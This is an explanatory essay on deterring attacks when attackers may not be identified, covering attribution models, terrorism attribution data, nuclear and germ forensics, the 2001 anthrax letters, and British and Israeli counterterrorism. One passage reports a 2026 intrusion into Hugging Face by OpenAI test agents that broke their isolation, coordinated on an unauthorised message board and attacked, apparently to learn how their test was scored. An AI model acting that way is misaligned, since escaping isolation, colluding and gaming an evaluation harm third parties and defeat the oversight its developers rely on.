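| **Wrong culprit:** the victim blames somebody else | Lowers a for the attacker and can raise f for whoever gets the blame | In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. |

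If the loss from retaliation in the state example is 100 instead of 1,000, the left side of the condition is 80 and the right side is still 40, so the threat deters. If the victim misses half of all attacks, a falls to 0.45 and the left side falls to 39.5, so the threat fails. For false alarms alone to make the threat fail, f would have to rise from 1 percent to more than 41 percent.

A victim that notices every attack but blames the wrong party half the time also has a = 0.45. But it also punishes innocent people, who may conclude that restraint is not worth much.

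### A model with several suspects

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of these errors, in which one defender faces several potential attackers. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets a chance to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The signal stands for everything investigators can find out, such as which systems the attacker hit, where the servers were and how the malicious code was written. The signal can also be that nothing seems wrong. Chance affects the signal, so attacks by different people, or no attack at all, can produce the same evidence.

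An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K when someone attacks and gains y from punishing the guilty party. This benefit might be revenge, a reputation for toughness or the disruption of an ongoing attack. Punishing an innocent party instead yields y − 1, a loss because y is always below 1. K is larger than y, so the defender would always rather avoid an attack than suffer one and retaliate. Each player knows its own x or y but has only a general idea of the others'.

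An attacker goes ahead if x is greater than a·r − f, the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. This is the earlier condition with L set to 1 and x in place of s·G − W. The risk of being blamed for somebody else's attack does not affect the decision, because the attacker cannot change it.

The defender retaliates against a suspect if y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. A defender whose y is 0.25 must therefore be more than 75 percent sure. How sure it can be depends on the evidence and on how often each suspect attacks. If there are no false alarms and every suspect is equally likely to get an opportunity, the probability that suspect 1 is guilty is:

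p₁q₁ ÷ (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ)

Here p is the share of opportunities to attack that a suspect takes, and q is the chance that an attack by that suspect would leave the evidence the defender has found.

### How one aggressive attacker shelters the others

Suppose the evidence fits two suspects equally well, so q is the same for each. The first attacks at 40 percent of its opportunities and the second at 10 percent. After an attack, the defender should put 80 percent of its suspicion on the first suspect (0.4 ÷ 0.5) and 20 percent on the second. If the first suspect's rate rises to 90 percent, the second's share falls to 10 percent (0.1 ÷ 1.0), even though its behavior and the quality of the evidence have not changed.

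The second suspect can now attack more safely. Assume for simplicity that its chance of suffering retaliation equals its share of the suspicion. An attack used to be worthwhile only if the gain exceeded 20 percent of the loss from retaliation, and now the gain only has to exceed 10 percent. If the second suspect responds by attacking at 30 percent of its opportunities, the first suspect's share of the suspicion falls from 90 to 75 percent, which makes the first bolder too. Baliga and colleagues prove more generally that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before.

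The process does not escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on relative rates. If both suspects doubled their attacks, their shares of the total would stay the same and neither would be safer. The model has only one equilibrium, meaning one combination of attack and retaliation rates that nobody would gain by changing. Suppose there were two, and consider the attacker whose rate is higher in the second by the largest proportion. That attacker would be more suspect in the second and face more retaliation, so it should attack less there, which is a contradiction.

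The result gives another reason to worry about attackers whom retaliation cannot deter. If an apocalyptic group attacks whenever it can, it draws suspicion away from any government whose attacks would leave similar evidence. That government may be harder to deter while the group exists, even if it has no contact with the group.

Some attackers deliberately hide behind other suspects. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already under suspicion because of its earlier hack of Sony Pictures. The model predicts that impostors will prefer to imitate attackers who are aggressive or easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is more convincing. Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of impostors is a key reason the United States has been reluctant to retaliate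 for intrusions traced to China.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, or if it can still tell suspects apart as well as before. But detecting an attack can be worse than missing it if the evidence is too weak to act on, because that evidence makes the defender less certain who attacked when someone else was responsible.

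Some improvements in identifying attackers backfire. Suppose an alarm goes off after three-quarters of North Korean attacks on the United States, but also in a quarter of the periods when North Korea does not attack. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea would lose three times as much from retaliation as it gains from an attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in a quarter of periods.

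Investigators then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they find in a quarter of all attacks. Retaliation is certain when they find it. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence. At the old attack rate, only 40 percent of such alarms would be genuine, so the United States would stop acting on them. The remaining one-in-four chance of punishment is too low to deter an attack whose benefit is a third of the penalty. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until it attacks a third of the time and half of the alarms without the code are genuine again.

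The other danger is detecting attacks without being able to tell who made them. In a hypothetical example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of Israel's attacks. Israel uses 80 percent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses half.

Iran then starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt is now ambiguous, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks leave evidence that points to Israel, so Iran loses confidence in that evidence as well and stops retaliating altogether. Israel also ends up attacking whenever it can, even though Iran now detects all of its attacks.

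These results assume that attackers know roughly what the defender can detect. An improvement in detection that is kept secret cannot backfire in this way, but it cannot deter attackers either.

### Deciding the response in advance

A defender who decides after each attack whether to retaliate considers only whether punishment is worthwhile then, because it can no longer prevent that attack. A defender who can commit to a rule beforehand, for instance through a military doctrine that commanders must follow, can also consider the attacks that the rule will prevent. Baliga and colleagues find that the best rule never makes any attacker attack more often, but it does not call for harsher retaliation in every case.

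In one example, a single attacker has an opportunity half the time. Informative evidence is three times as likely after an attack as when nothing has happened, while uninformative evidence appears a third of the time in either case. Without committing to a policy in advance, the defender retaliates half the time after either kind, and the attacker uses every opportunity. The best commitment raises retaliation to 75 percent after informative evidence and cuts it to zero after uninformative evidence. The attacker then attacks only when its gain is large, and the overall chance of an attack falls from 50 to 25 percent.

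A defender can stop retaliating on uninformative evidence without weakening deterrence, because attacking does not make that evidence any more likely. The same reasoning counts against a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, since a server's location is weak evidence of who used it.

The model also implies that a defender should direct new threats at the adversaries most likely to be deterred, who may not be the most aggressive ones. American cyber strategy in 2018, however, concentrated on Russia and China.

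Baliga and colleagues illustrate the model with real cases but do not test it on data. They assume that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, and that every attacker would rather avoid retaliation. The second assumption excludes attackers who want to provoke retaliation.

### How often investigators name the attackers

There are data on how often those responsible for terrorist attacks are identified. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Lieber and Press examined the fear that a government might secretly give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon and escape retaliation because nobody could prove where the weapon came from. This fear had helped to justify the invasion of Iraq.

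No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press used ordinary terrorist attacks as a substitute. They took a decade of incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, maintained at the University of Maryland, and calculated how often the group responsible was identified.

| Attacks | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or on a major ally's territory | 97% (36 of 37) |

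The rate rises with the number of deaths, apparently because governments try harder to solve the worst attacks. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief by the same two scholars, credits phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. In a discussion below their 2013 blog post *The Sham of All Fears*, Press adds that the United States had firmly identified al-Qaeda as responsible for September 11 well before the group claimed the attack.

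After identifying the group, investigators would still have to identify its sponsor. Lieber and Press think this would be easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and most sponsored groups have only one or two backers. Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government would also want to entrust the weapon to a skilled group it had worked with for years, and investigators would link that group to the government before any other.

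They conclude that giving a nuclear weapon to terrorists would be as suicidal as using it directly. A leader who did not fear retaliation could launch the weapon himself, and one who did would still risk retaliation against his country if the attack were traced to him. A reader of the blog post suggested that such a government could blame a rogue part of its own security forces. Press replied that this would mean relying on the mercy of enemies who had just lost a city.

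### Objections to the attribution rates

The most practical objection is that terrorists might steal nuclear material that no government would give them. In *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a deliberate handover is very unlikely but considers theft a more realistic danger. The world then had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of it poorly guarded. In *Article Review 25* (2013), Leah notes that an individual could also supply the material, as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan might have done. Tracing stolen uranium would identify a careless owner, who is a poor target for retaliation. Lieber and Press did not claim to have ruled out theft, so this objection limits the scope of their argument but does not refute it.

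Investigators may also look more capable than they are because some groups claim responsibility for their attacks. Min's *Taking Responsibility* finds that extremists are more likely to claim attacks that cause many casualties and attacks on democracies, which are also the attacks with the highest attribution rates. A government that wanted to hide its role would choose a group that could keep quiet, so the attribution rate for unclaimed attacks would be a better guide. The highest rate is also based on only 37 attacks, 36 of which were attributed, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86 percent.

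Conventional attacks may also be a poor guide to nuclear ones. Leah finds it convincing that a nuclear attack would be easier to trace, because nuclear material has far fewer sources than explosives and guns. The investigation would also be much larger. But a government planning such an attack would take far more care over secrecy than an ordinary terrorist group does, and the explosion might kill everyone who had handled the bomb.

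For governments, the conclusion holds even if the rates are large overestimates. In the state example, a 5 percent chance of being both identified and retaliated against was just enough to deter, because the loss was so large. A leader considering a nuclear handover risks a loss at least as large.

Even an attribution rate of 97 percent did not deter the terrorist groups behind those 37 attacks. Some probably wanted the credit, and others may have expected to survive the response. The database includes only attacks that went ahead, so it does not show how many other groups held back for fear of being identified.

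In *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024), the National Academies similarly expect the prospect of being identified to deter governments and many groups, whose leaders want to survive and protect their reputations. The Academies are much less hopeful about deterring millenarian groups, which believe that a great cataclysm will transform the world and may want retaliation to bring on a wider war.

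### Tracing nuclear material

Nuclear forensics tries to trace the material in a bomb to its source. Uranium and plutonium contain different isotopes, or varieties of the same element, in proportions that depend on the mine, enrichment plant or reactor they came from. Investigators can compare the isotopes in debris from an explosion with those in samples of known origin. The method works well only if they have samples from the country that produced the material, and the American collection has gaps.

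*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* says it is uncertain whether such methods could deter anonymous attacks, and recommends that the United States keep its public threats broad and ambiguous. In their brief, Lieber and Press agree that forensics has gaps but object to officials complaining about them publicly, because an enemy might conclude that it could attack anonymously. They think attribution depends mainly on ordinary intelligence work, with forensic evidence only adding to it.

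### Tracing a disease

A nuclear explosion is obvious, but an outbreak of disease may be natural, accidental or deliberate, so investigators have to establish that an attack happened before they can look for the attacker. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), gives two examples of how long it can take to find an outbreak's origin. It took nearly 20 years to establish that a 1979 outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from an accident at a biological weapons plant, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute after more than six years.

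Germs are harder to trace to an owner than uranium. They reproduce, so someone who steals a tiny sample can grow as much as he needs, and the laboratory may never notice the loss. Several laboratories may hold the same strain, and some dangerous species also live in soil or animals.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters made it clear that this was an attack, and scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain. But many research laboratories used that strain, so a large number of people might have had access to it.

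The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, over the 2001 anthrax letters. The government later cleared him and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By 2008 investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself that July, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In August, nearly seven years after the letters were sent, the Justice Department announced that he had acted alone. It closed the case in 2010.

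Scientists found four rare genetic variants among the spores. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for these variants. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to a single flask that Ivins controlled. Other people had access to material from the flask, so the FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as the late hours Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory before the letters went out.

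In 2011 a National Research Council committee that reviewed the science found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Because Ivins had died, no court tested the rest of the case. Some scientists and members of Congress still doubt that he was guilty, or that he acted alone.

Investigators in the case suspected the wrong person and, if the Justice Department is right, nobody could punish the culprit by the time it named him. The investigators were also working within their own country, where they could question witnesses and demand samples. They would have had much less power if the evidence had led to a foreign government's laboratory.

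### What genetic methods can do now

Investigators in 2001 were looking for small mutations in a natural strain. An engineered organism may contain more clues, because laboratories tend to reuse certain stretches of DNA and join them in characteristic ways. A machine-learning system can learn to associate these habits with a particular laboratory.

In a 2020 competition, such a system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9 percent of the engineered DNA sequences it was given. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also describe PlasmidGPT, a model reported in 2026 and trained on more than 153,000 sequences. It can recognise patterns associated with particular laboratories and help design new DNA.

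The competition was easier than a real investigation in several ways. It used plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that researchers routinely share, rather than whole pathogens. These systems can recognise only laboratories whose work is in their training data, and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs are mostly missing from public collections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that covering those laboratories would take 10 to 100 times as much data.

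An error rate of 18 percent is also too high to justify retaliation by itself. A government that insists on being 90 percent sure would need other evidence. Naming a laboratory also does not identify the employee, thief or customer who used its material, and a clever attacker might copy another laboratory's habits. Researchers do not yet know whether AI tools will make it easy to disguise or remove such traces.

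The model of attribution errors suggests that if investigators became good at recognising the work of known laboratories, they might treat an unfamiliar design as evidence that none of those laboratories was responsible. A government that could disguise its work would then be less likely to be blamed than it is now.

### How prepared the United States is

The attribution chapter of *Deterrence by Resilience* argues that reliable methods would deter biological attacks, because anyone planning one would have to expect exposure and punishment. It advises the United States to have such methods working before an attack and to advertise them. But according to the chapter's own assessment, in August 2026 the country was far from ready:

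- Programmes to detect known germs were fragmented and short of money.
- Methods for recognising engineered organisms were at an early stage of research.
- No national system could spot unfamiliar biological signatures, or quickly combine health data with police and intelligence files.
- Access to foreign samples and data was shrinking, partly because the United States had left the World Health Organization.

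In 2025 the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion in public health funding from states and local governments, including $8.9 billion tied to grants that support disease monitoring and laboratories. A court ordered the money restored in the 23 states that had sued and in the District of Columbia while the case continues. Losing this monitoring makes it harder to know what disease patterns are normal, and so to notice an abnormal one.

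Agencies also want different things from the same evidence. Police need to preserve samples for a trial, while doctors and drug developers need to share them quickly. No single federal authority oversees the procedures for settling such conflicts. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but nobody has used this procedure for a biological attack.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to turn an existing research programme, FELIX, into a permanent service with a library of engineering signatures. They also list weaknesses publicly, which Lieber and Press criticised in the nuclear case. Doing so may encourage an attacker, but Congress is unlikely to pay for improvements unless someone explains why they are necessary.

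### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A recent computer attack shows that a victim can detect an intrusion well before anyone knows who was responsible. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The source was unknown until 20 July, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of these agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

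A fuller explanation came five weeks later, on 26 August, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

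Hugging Face established that somebody had broken in. OpenAI, which was running the agents, identified them as the probable source and then moved to contain them. METR explained what the agents had been doing. If someone had been running a downloaded model on his own computers, no company could have recognised the agents as its own.

Identifying a probable source within seven days of the attack's end was fast compared with the anthrax case. But if Hugging Face had been a government under pressure to strike back within hours, it would have had to guess, and a hostile state would have been a more obvious suspect than an American company's test. OpenAI also had not meant to attack anyone, so a threat of retaliation could have influenced it only by making it more careful beforehand.

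### Attackers who do not mind being identified

Better attribution does not help deter an attacker who has nothing to lose. If he wants the retaliation, better attribution makes attacking more attractive, just as a more credible threat does.

Identifying an attacker who wants destruction can still help the police find his accomplices and stop a second attack, and it can keep a government from bombing the wrong country. The prospect of being identified may also deter people who have something to lose. Whoever sent the anthrax letters tried to stay anonymous, which suggests that he was such a person and might have held back if he had expected investigators to trace the spores. But when a gunman films his own attack and expects to die at the scene, the police usually know his name within hours, and that gives others who want to die the same way no reason to stop.

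## Whether the threat is believed and restraint is rewarded

After investigators identify an attacker, the victim's government must still decide whether to punish him. In the condition for deterrence, r is the attacker's estimate, before he acts, of the chance that the government will retaliate, and f is his estimate of the chance that he will suffer even if he does not attack. A government with a strong army and good detectives can still fail to deter him if he thinks it will not retaliate, or that it will punish him even if he does not attack.

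### Reasons to retaliate after the damage is done

Retaliation cannot undo an attack. It costs money and kills people, possibly including bystanders, and may start a larger war, so a government that considers only what it can still change might reasonably do nothing. An attacker who expects this will ignore the threat. Strategists call this the commitment problem. They usually answer that a government may retaliate anyway to protect its reputation, because it committed itself in advance, or because of domestic pressure.

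A government concerned for its reputation retaliates now to discourage later attacks. Suppose retaliating would do the government 30 units of harm and a later attack would do it 200. Retaliating is worthwhile if it makes that attack 20 percentage points less likely, which prevents 40 units of harm on average, but not if it makes the attack only 10 points less likely, which prevents 20.

When retaliation destroys a group, other groups may still learn from it. Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, points out that future opponents can be the real target of a deterrent operation. By the same reasoning, a group can learn from how the government has treated others before it attacks. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, lists attacks on Americans from Tehran in 1979 to the USS Cole in 2000 that he says the United States never meaningfully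 answered. Osama bin Laden called the country a "paper tiger".

A reputation for retaliating deters the next attacker only if he thinks his own case is similar. A government that sponsors militants might conclude from the fall of the Taliban that the United States would remove it too, and Fisher thinks this may partly explain why Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003. An apocalyptic sect planning a single enormous attack has few predecessors to study. The government it attacks would also have few similar groups to deter by retaliating.

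Prior commitment can strengthen deterrence in the model by Baliga and colleagues. A government can bind itself before any attack, for instance by signing a treaty, stationing troops where an attack would kill them, or pledging publicly to respond. The attacker only has to know about the commitment beforehand, so the commitment can influence even a group that would not survive the response. But a government that might have to bomb a country over an outbreak of uncertain origin will want exceptions, and each exception an attacker can exploit lowers r.

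Domestic pressure can make a government retaliate even when its leader sees no benefit. Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, quotes Moshe Sharett, Israel's prime minister in the mid-1950s. After attackers killed two Israelis, Sharett said the rage of the public and the army "must be defused", although he did not believe a reprisal would improve security. Pressure like this makes some response likely whether or not the group survives to learn from it. But the response may not be the right one, because angry voters may demand the broad bombing that a provoker wants.

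Retaliating against a group that could attack again also has an immediate benefit, because capturing its members may prevent the next attack. The commitment problem is therefore worst when no attacker is left to stop, as after a suicide attack by a man acting alone, or when the attacker's sponsor could strike back with nuclear weapons.

### Punishment for those who hold back

Suppose a group thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the government will identify it after an attack, and a 50 percent chance that the government would then retaliate. By its own estimate, its chance of punishment if it attacks is 25 percent. It would lose 1,000 from retaliation, and it values the attack at 40 more than refraining. Whether the threat deters the group depends on f.

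| Chance of punishment without attacking (f) | Punishment that attacking adds | Gain from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 40 | Deters |
| 0.20 | 50 | 40 | Deters |
| 0.21 | 40 | 40 | Just deters |
| 0.25 | 0 | 40 | Fails |

A threat that deters attackers when f is 0.20 fails when f is 0.25, even if the penalty rises to 10,000. To restore deterrence, the government has to become better at finding attackers, more likely to punish them, or less likely to punish everyone else.

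A group that a state has promised to destroy is in roughly the position described in the last row. After Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, took control of the Gaza Strip in 2007, Israel blockaded the territory, hoping to bring down its government. Kirchofer argues that Hamas chose to escalate because halting its rockets would not have ended the blockade. He cites Schelling's advice to leave an enemy "some tolerable recourse" so that he does not fight like a trapped animal.

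Israel's treatment of Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, a hard-line Hamas leader, shows how a threat can work briefly and then lose its implied promise that restraint will be rewarded. In June 2003 Israel tried to kill him and failed. According to an Israeli general whom Kirchofer quotes, Rantisi changed his mind overnight about accepting a ceasefire. Hamas agreed to one soon afterwards, and more than a month passed without Hamas violence. Both sides then resumed their attacks, and Israel killed Rantisi in April 2004. His killing gave other leaders less reason to think a truce would keep them alive, although Israel could answer that Hamas had not kept the truce.

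Restraint may also need a reward beyond safety. In the 1990s the Palestinian Authority, which governed parts of the West Bank and Gaza, imprisoned many Hamas members. Its leaders told Ami Ayalon, then head of Israel's internal security service, that they did this only because their people expected a state, and that they would stop when that hope was gone. The Authority released Hamas prisoners after negotiations with Israel collapsed.

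### Threats during a war

A state trying to destroy a group cannot credibly promise to leave it alone, so it seems unable to deter the group. The political scientist Alex Wilner argues that threats can still limit what the group does during the fighting, which he calls intra-war deterrence. He adds that the state can also try to deter the people around the group, such as a banker or a host government, while it fights the group itself.

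Suppose a group under attack expects to lose 600 units of value whatever it does. It could gain 100 by using a chemical weapon, but the state threatens to impose a further loss of 300 if it does. The threat deters the group if it thinks the chance of that further loss is at least one-third. But the state must have held some punishment back, because a group that expects to lose everything anyway has nothing more to lose and may as well use its worst weapons first.

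The 1991 Gulf War is a common example, although the adversary was a state. Before the fighting began, as Fisher recounts, the American secretary of state gave Iraq's foreign minister a note warning that chemical or biological attacks could bring nuclear reprisals. Iraq did not use those weapons against American forces. The Americans had also limited their aims to freeing Kuwait, so Saddam Hussein could hope to stay in power if he held the weapons back. They had also warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraqi troops set hundreds of wells on fire. Fisher says only that the threat "purportedly" deterred Saddam, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

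### Limits on harming civilians

The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians and attacks likely to harm them out of proportion to the military gain. A group that lives among civilians can therefore expect a law-abiding government to refrain from some kinds of retaliation. Fisher thinks this is the main obstacle to the United States deterring terrorists, and he describes it as the country's "humanity, civility, and idealism". He argues that deterrence would require threats of regime change, nuclear strikes and the killing of terrorists' relatives, and that nobody believes Americans would accept all of that.

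A threat will not frighten an enemy much if the government's own citizens immediately reject it. In 2005 Tom Tancredo, a Republican congressman, drew wide condemnation when he said the United States could consider "taking out" Muslim holy sites after a nuclear terrorist attack.

Fisher's conclusion depends on the assumption that only the most severe threats could work. He also quotes the observation that bigger and more indiscriminate threats are often less believable, which counts against his own proposals. A financier has more reason to fear the seizure of his assets than the destruction of a city, because a court would readily order the seizure and a president would probably refuse to order the destruction. Legal limits rule out the threat to destroy a city but don't affect the threat to seize assets.

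The limits also help with assurance, because punishing a whole district for an attack raises f for residents who had no part in it, as Israel's precautionary house demolitions did. Sparing civilians gives up whatever deterrence their suffering might produce, but it preserves the difference between how people are treated if they attack and if they hold back.

Morgan also objects to nuclear retaliation in particular. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since the United States used them twice in 1945. If terrorists used them, he argues, a nuclear reply would further damage the norm against their use, and governments trying to stop the spread of these weapons could hardly approve of it. He would rather threaten people who supply materials, money and transport, and use law as well as force against them.

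### What the United States threatens

In 2007 Fisher described American policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "calculated ambiguity". The United States reserved the right to respond with "overwhelming force" and kept all its options open. He thought this vagueness made the country seem to lack resolve and wanted it to say plainly that it would overthrow governments that gave terrorists such weapons.

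Since 2008 the US government has been more specific about whom it would punish but not about how. That year President Bush's national security adviser said the United States would hold "fully accountable" any state, terrorist group or other non-state actor that helped terrorists obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, including by providing money, expertise or a safe haven. The Obama administration repeated this warning in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy. The 2018 review, under President Trump, added that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States or its allies could lead the United States to consider "the ultimate form of retaliation". The Biden administration's 2022 review said more generally that the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, to defend vital interests.

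Criminal penalties protect the innocent better than a military reprisal would, because they apply to individuals and prosecutors have to prove guilt in court. Under federal statutes, anyone who makes or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or organisation do so, can go to prison for life. Using a weapon of mass destruction can bring the death penalty if anyone dies.

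The word "accountable" lets a president choose a response that fits the evidence. But a careless government can't be sure whether losing a pathogen would count as enabling an attack, so it may hide the loss. In December 2025 President Trump widened the category by designating illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. Because the label now covers drug smuggling as well as nuclear terrorism, both kinds of offender have less idea what response to expect.

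### British measures in Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA fought from 1969 to end British rule in Northern Ireland. *A nasty victory*, a chapter on the British campaign against it, attributes 1,822 deaths to the group, almost twice as many as it attributes to the Basque group ETA. In the early years, the IRA practically controlled several neighbourhoods in Belfast and Derry, and the police and army could not safely enter its strongholds.

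LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, tested whether six prominent British measures taken between 1969 and 1992 deterred republican attacks or provoked more. The measures included a curfew during which troops searched homes for weapons and a policy of treating IRA prisoners as ordinary criminals. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely the next attack is at any moment given that it has not yet happened, and checked whether that likelihood changed after each measure.

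LaFree and colleagues found more support overall for backlash than for deterrence. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, attacks became more likely after three of the six measures and less likely after one, while the other two had no clear effect. The measure after which attacks became less likely was Operation Motorman in July 1972, when the army sent in more than 30,000 troops.

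Motorman is weak evidence for deterrence by punishment. The army launched it to retake neighbourhoods it had been unable to enter, and soldiers on those streets made attacks physically harder, which is denial. The hazard model cannot separate that effect from fear of punishment. The operation also came in the most violent year of the conflict, so some decline was likely anyway.

The evidence of backlash has a similar weakness. Governments tend to adopt harsh measures when they expect trouble, so attacks might have increased anyway. The study covers one conflict and six measures, some of which were in force at the same time.

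*A nasty victory* gives force a more important role. Both views could be right if particular measures provoked attacks in the following months while decades of military pressure persuaded IRA leaders that they could not win. The IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, and the 1998 peace agreement gave its political allies a share of government. Republicans could then gain from restraint, in addition to fearing the consequences of further fighting.

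### Israeli repression and concessions

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, directly compared punishments with rewards. They argue that people who avoid punishment are still left in the situation that led to terrorism, so governments should also make peaceful behaviour more attractive. In the condition for deterrence, that means raising W, the value of refraining. For someone who would lose 1,000 to retaliation, raising W by 10 has the same effect as raising the chance of being punished for an attack by one percentage point, or by 20 points for someone who would lose only 50.

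The researchers used a computer program to search 243,448 Reuters articles for actions by the Israeli government between June 1987 and December 2004. Research assistants checked the results and corrected errors in about 30 percent of them. This left 6,070 actions, over 90 percent of which concerned Palestinians. The researchers rated each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force and recorded whether it singled out suspects or affected people in general. For example, a raid on a militant's hideout would count as selective repression, and lifting a curfew as a general concession.

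They then tested whether the number of actions in one month predicted the number of Palestinian attacks in the next, using data on 1,208 attacks. They controlled for attacks in the previous four months, because past violence influences both later violence and the government's response. They left out 1993 because the company that first collected the attack records had lost the boxes for that year.

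Israeli repression did not reduce attacks in any of the periods studied. During the second Intifada, from September 2000 to the end of 2004, each additional repressive action was associated with about 2 percent more attacks the following month, and each additional conciliatory action with about 5 percent fewer. Israel averaged 30 repressive and 8 conciliatory actions a month in those years.

General repression was linked to more attacks in that period, while the result for selective repression was not statistically significant. But the two estimates are almost the same size, and the one for selective repression is less precise, so the difference in significance is poor evidence that selective repression was harmless. The broad category may also hide particular punishments that worked, as punitive house demolitions seem to have done for a short time.

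The evidence for concessions is weaker before 2000. During the first Intifada and the years of the Oslo peace process, attacks rose after a few concessions and fell back only when there were many. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a few gestures may have seemed insincere. Their estimates for the whole period show that attacks peaked at eight conciliatory actions a month, and imply that attacks fell below the level expected with no concessions only at about 16 a month, roughly double the average. So most of the evidence for concessions comes from the 52 months of the second Intifada.

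Other problems affect both results. Israel may have made concessions when it expected calm and sent in troops when its spies expected an attack, and past attacks are only a partial guide to what it expected. The data count the signing of a peace accord and the lifting of one curfew as one action each. Israel also used general repression in every month but one, so the study cannot show what would have happened if it had only made concessions. Dugan and Chenoweth do not recommend concessions alone.

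Indiscriminate force has reduced attacks elsewhere. Dugan and Chenoweth cite a study by the political scientist Jason Lyall, which found that such force cut insurgent attacks in Chechnya by about 24 percent over three months. Killing civilians is wrong even where it reduces attacks, but it evidently does not always provoke a backlash.

### Hamas before and after October 2023

In 2017 Kirchofer thought Israel had largely deterred Hamas. In his account, Hamas learned from each round of retaliation that it could not win, and Israel then tolerated less violence than before. He calls the result deterrence by denial because Hamas gave up hope of success, although much of the effect came from punishment. The general process is called cumulative deterrence.

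His best evidence was the calm after the Gaza war of 2014. Hamas had rebuilt its stock of rockets, and its political position had not changed much, yet it stopped firing and arrested members of smaller groups that tried to. Israel had also said publicly during its two most recent large operations that it did not intend to overthrow the Hamas government, which gave Hamas a chance to keep power by holding its fire.

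Earlier successes were less clear. Hamas suicide attacks fell sharply after 2003 and ended by 2007, but Israel had also built a barrier in the West Bank and improved its intelligence. By 2004, according to one account Kirchofer cites, Israel's security service was stopping 95 percent of attempts. Meanwhile, Hamas began to fire more rockets and mortars, which Israel had treated as less serious. Together, retaliation and better defences changed how Hamas attacked more than they reduced its willingness to fight.

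The calm after 2014 did not last. In May 2021 Hamas fired rockets towards Jerusalem and fought an eleven-day war with Israel. On 7 October 2023 it led an attack on southern Israel in which gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

Hamas should have been easier to deter than most groups. In *Israeli Deterrence and the October 7 Attack*, published by the Israeli security research institute INSS, Amir Lupovici notes that Hamas governed a territory and a population and wanted international legitimacy. He thinks it attacked when it did in large part because it feared its situation was about to get worse, as Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia while neglecting the Palestinians. That would lower W, so a threat that had been strong enough before might no longer deter it.

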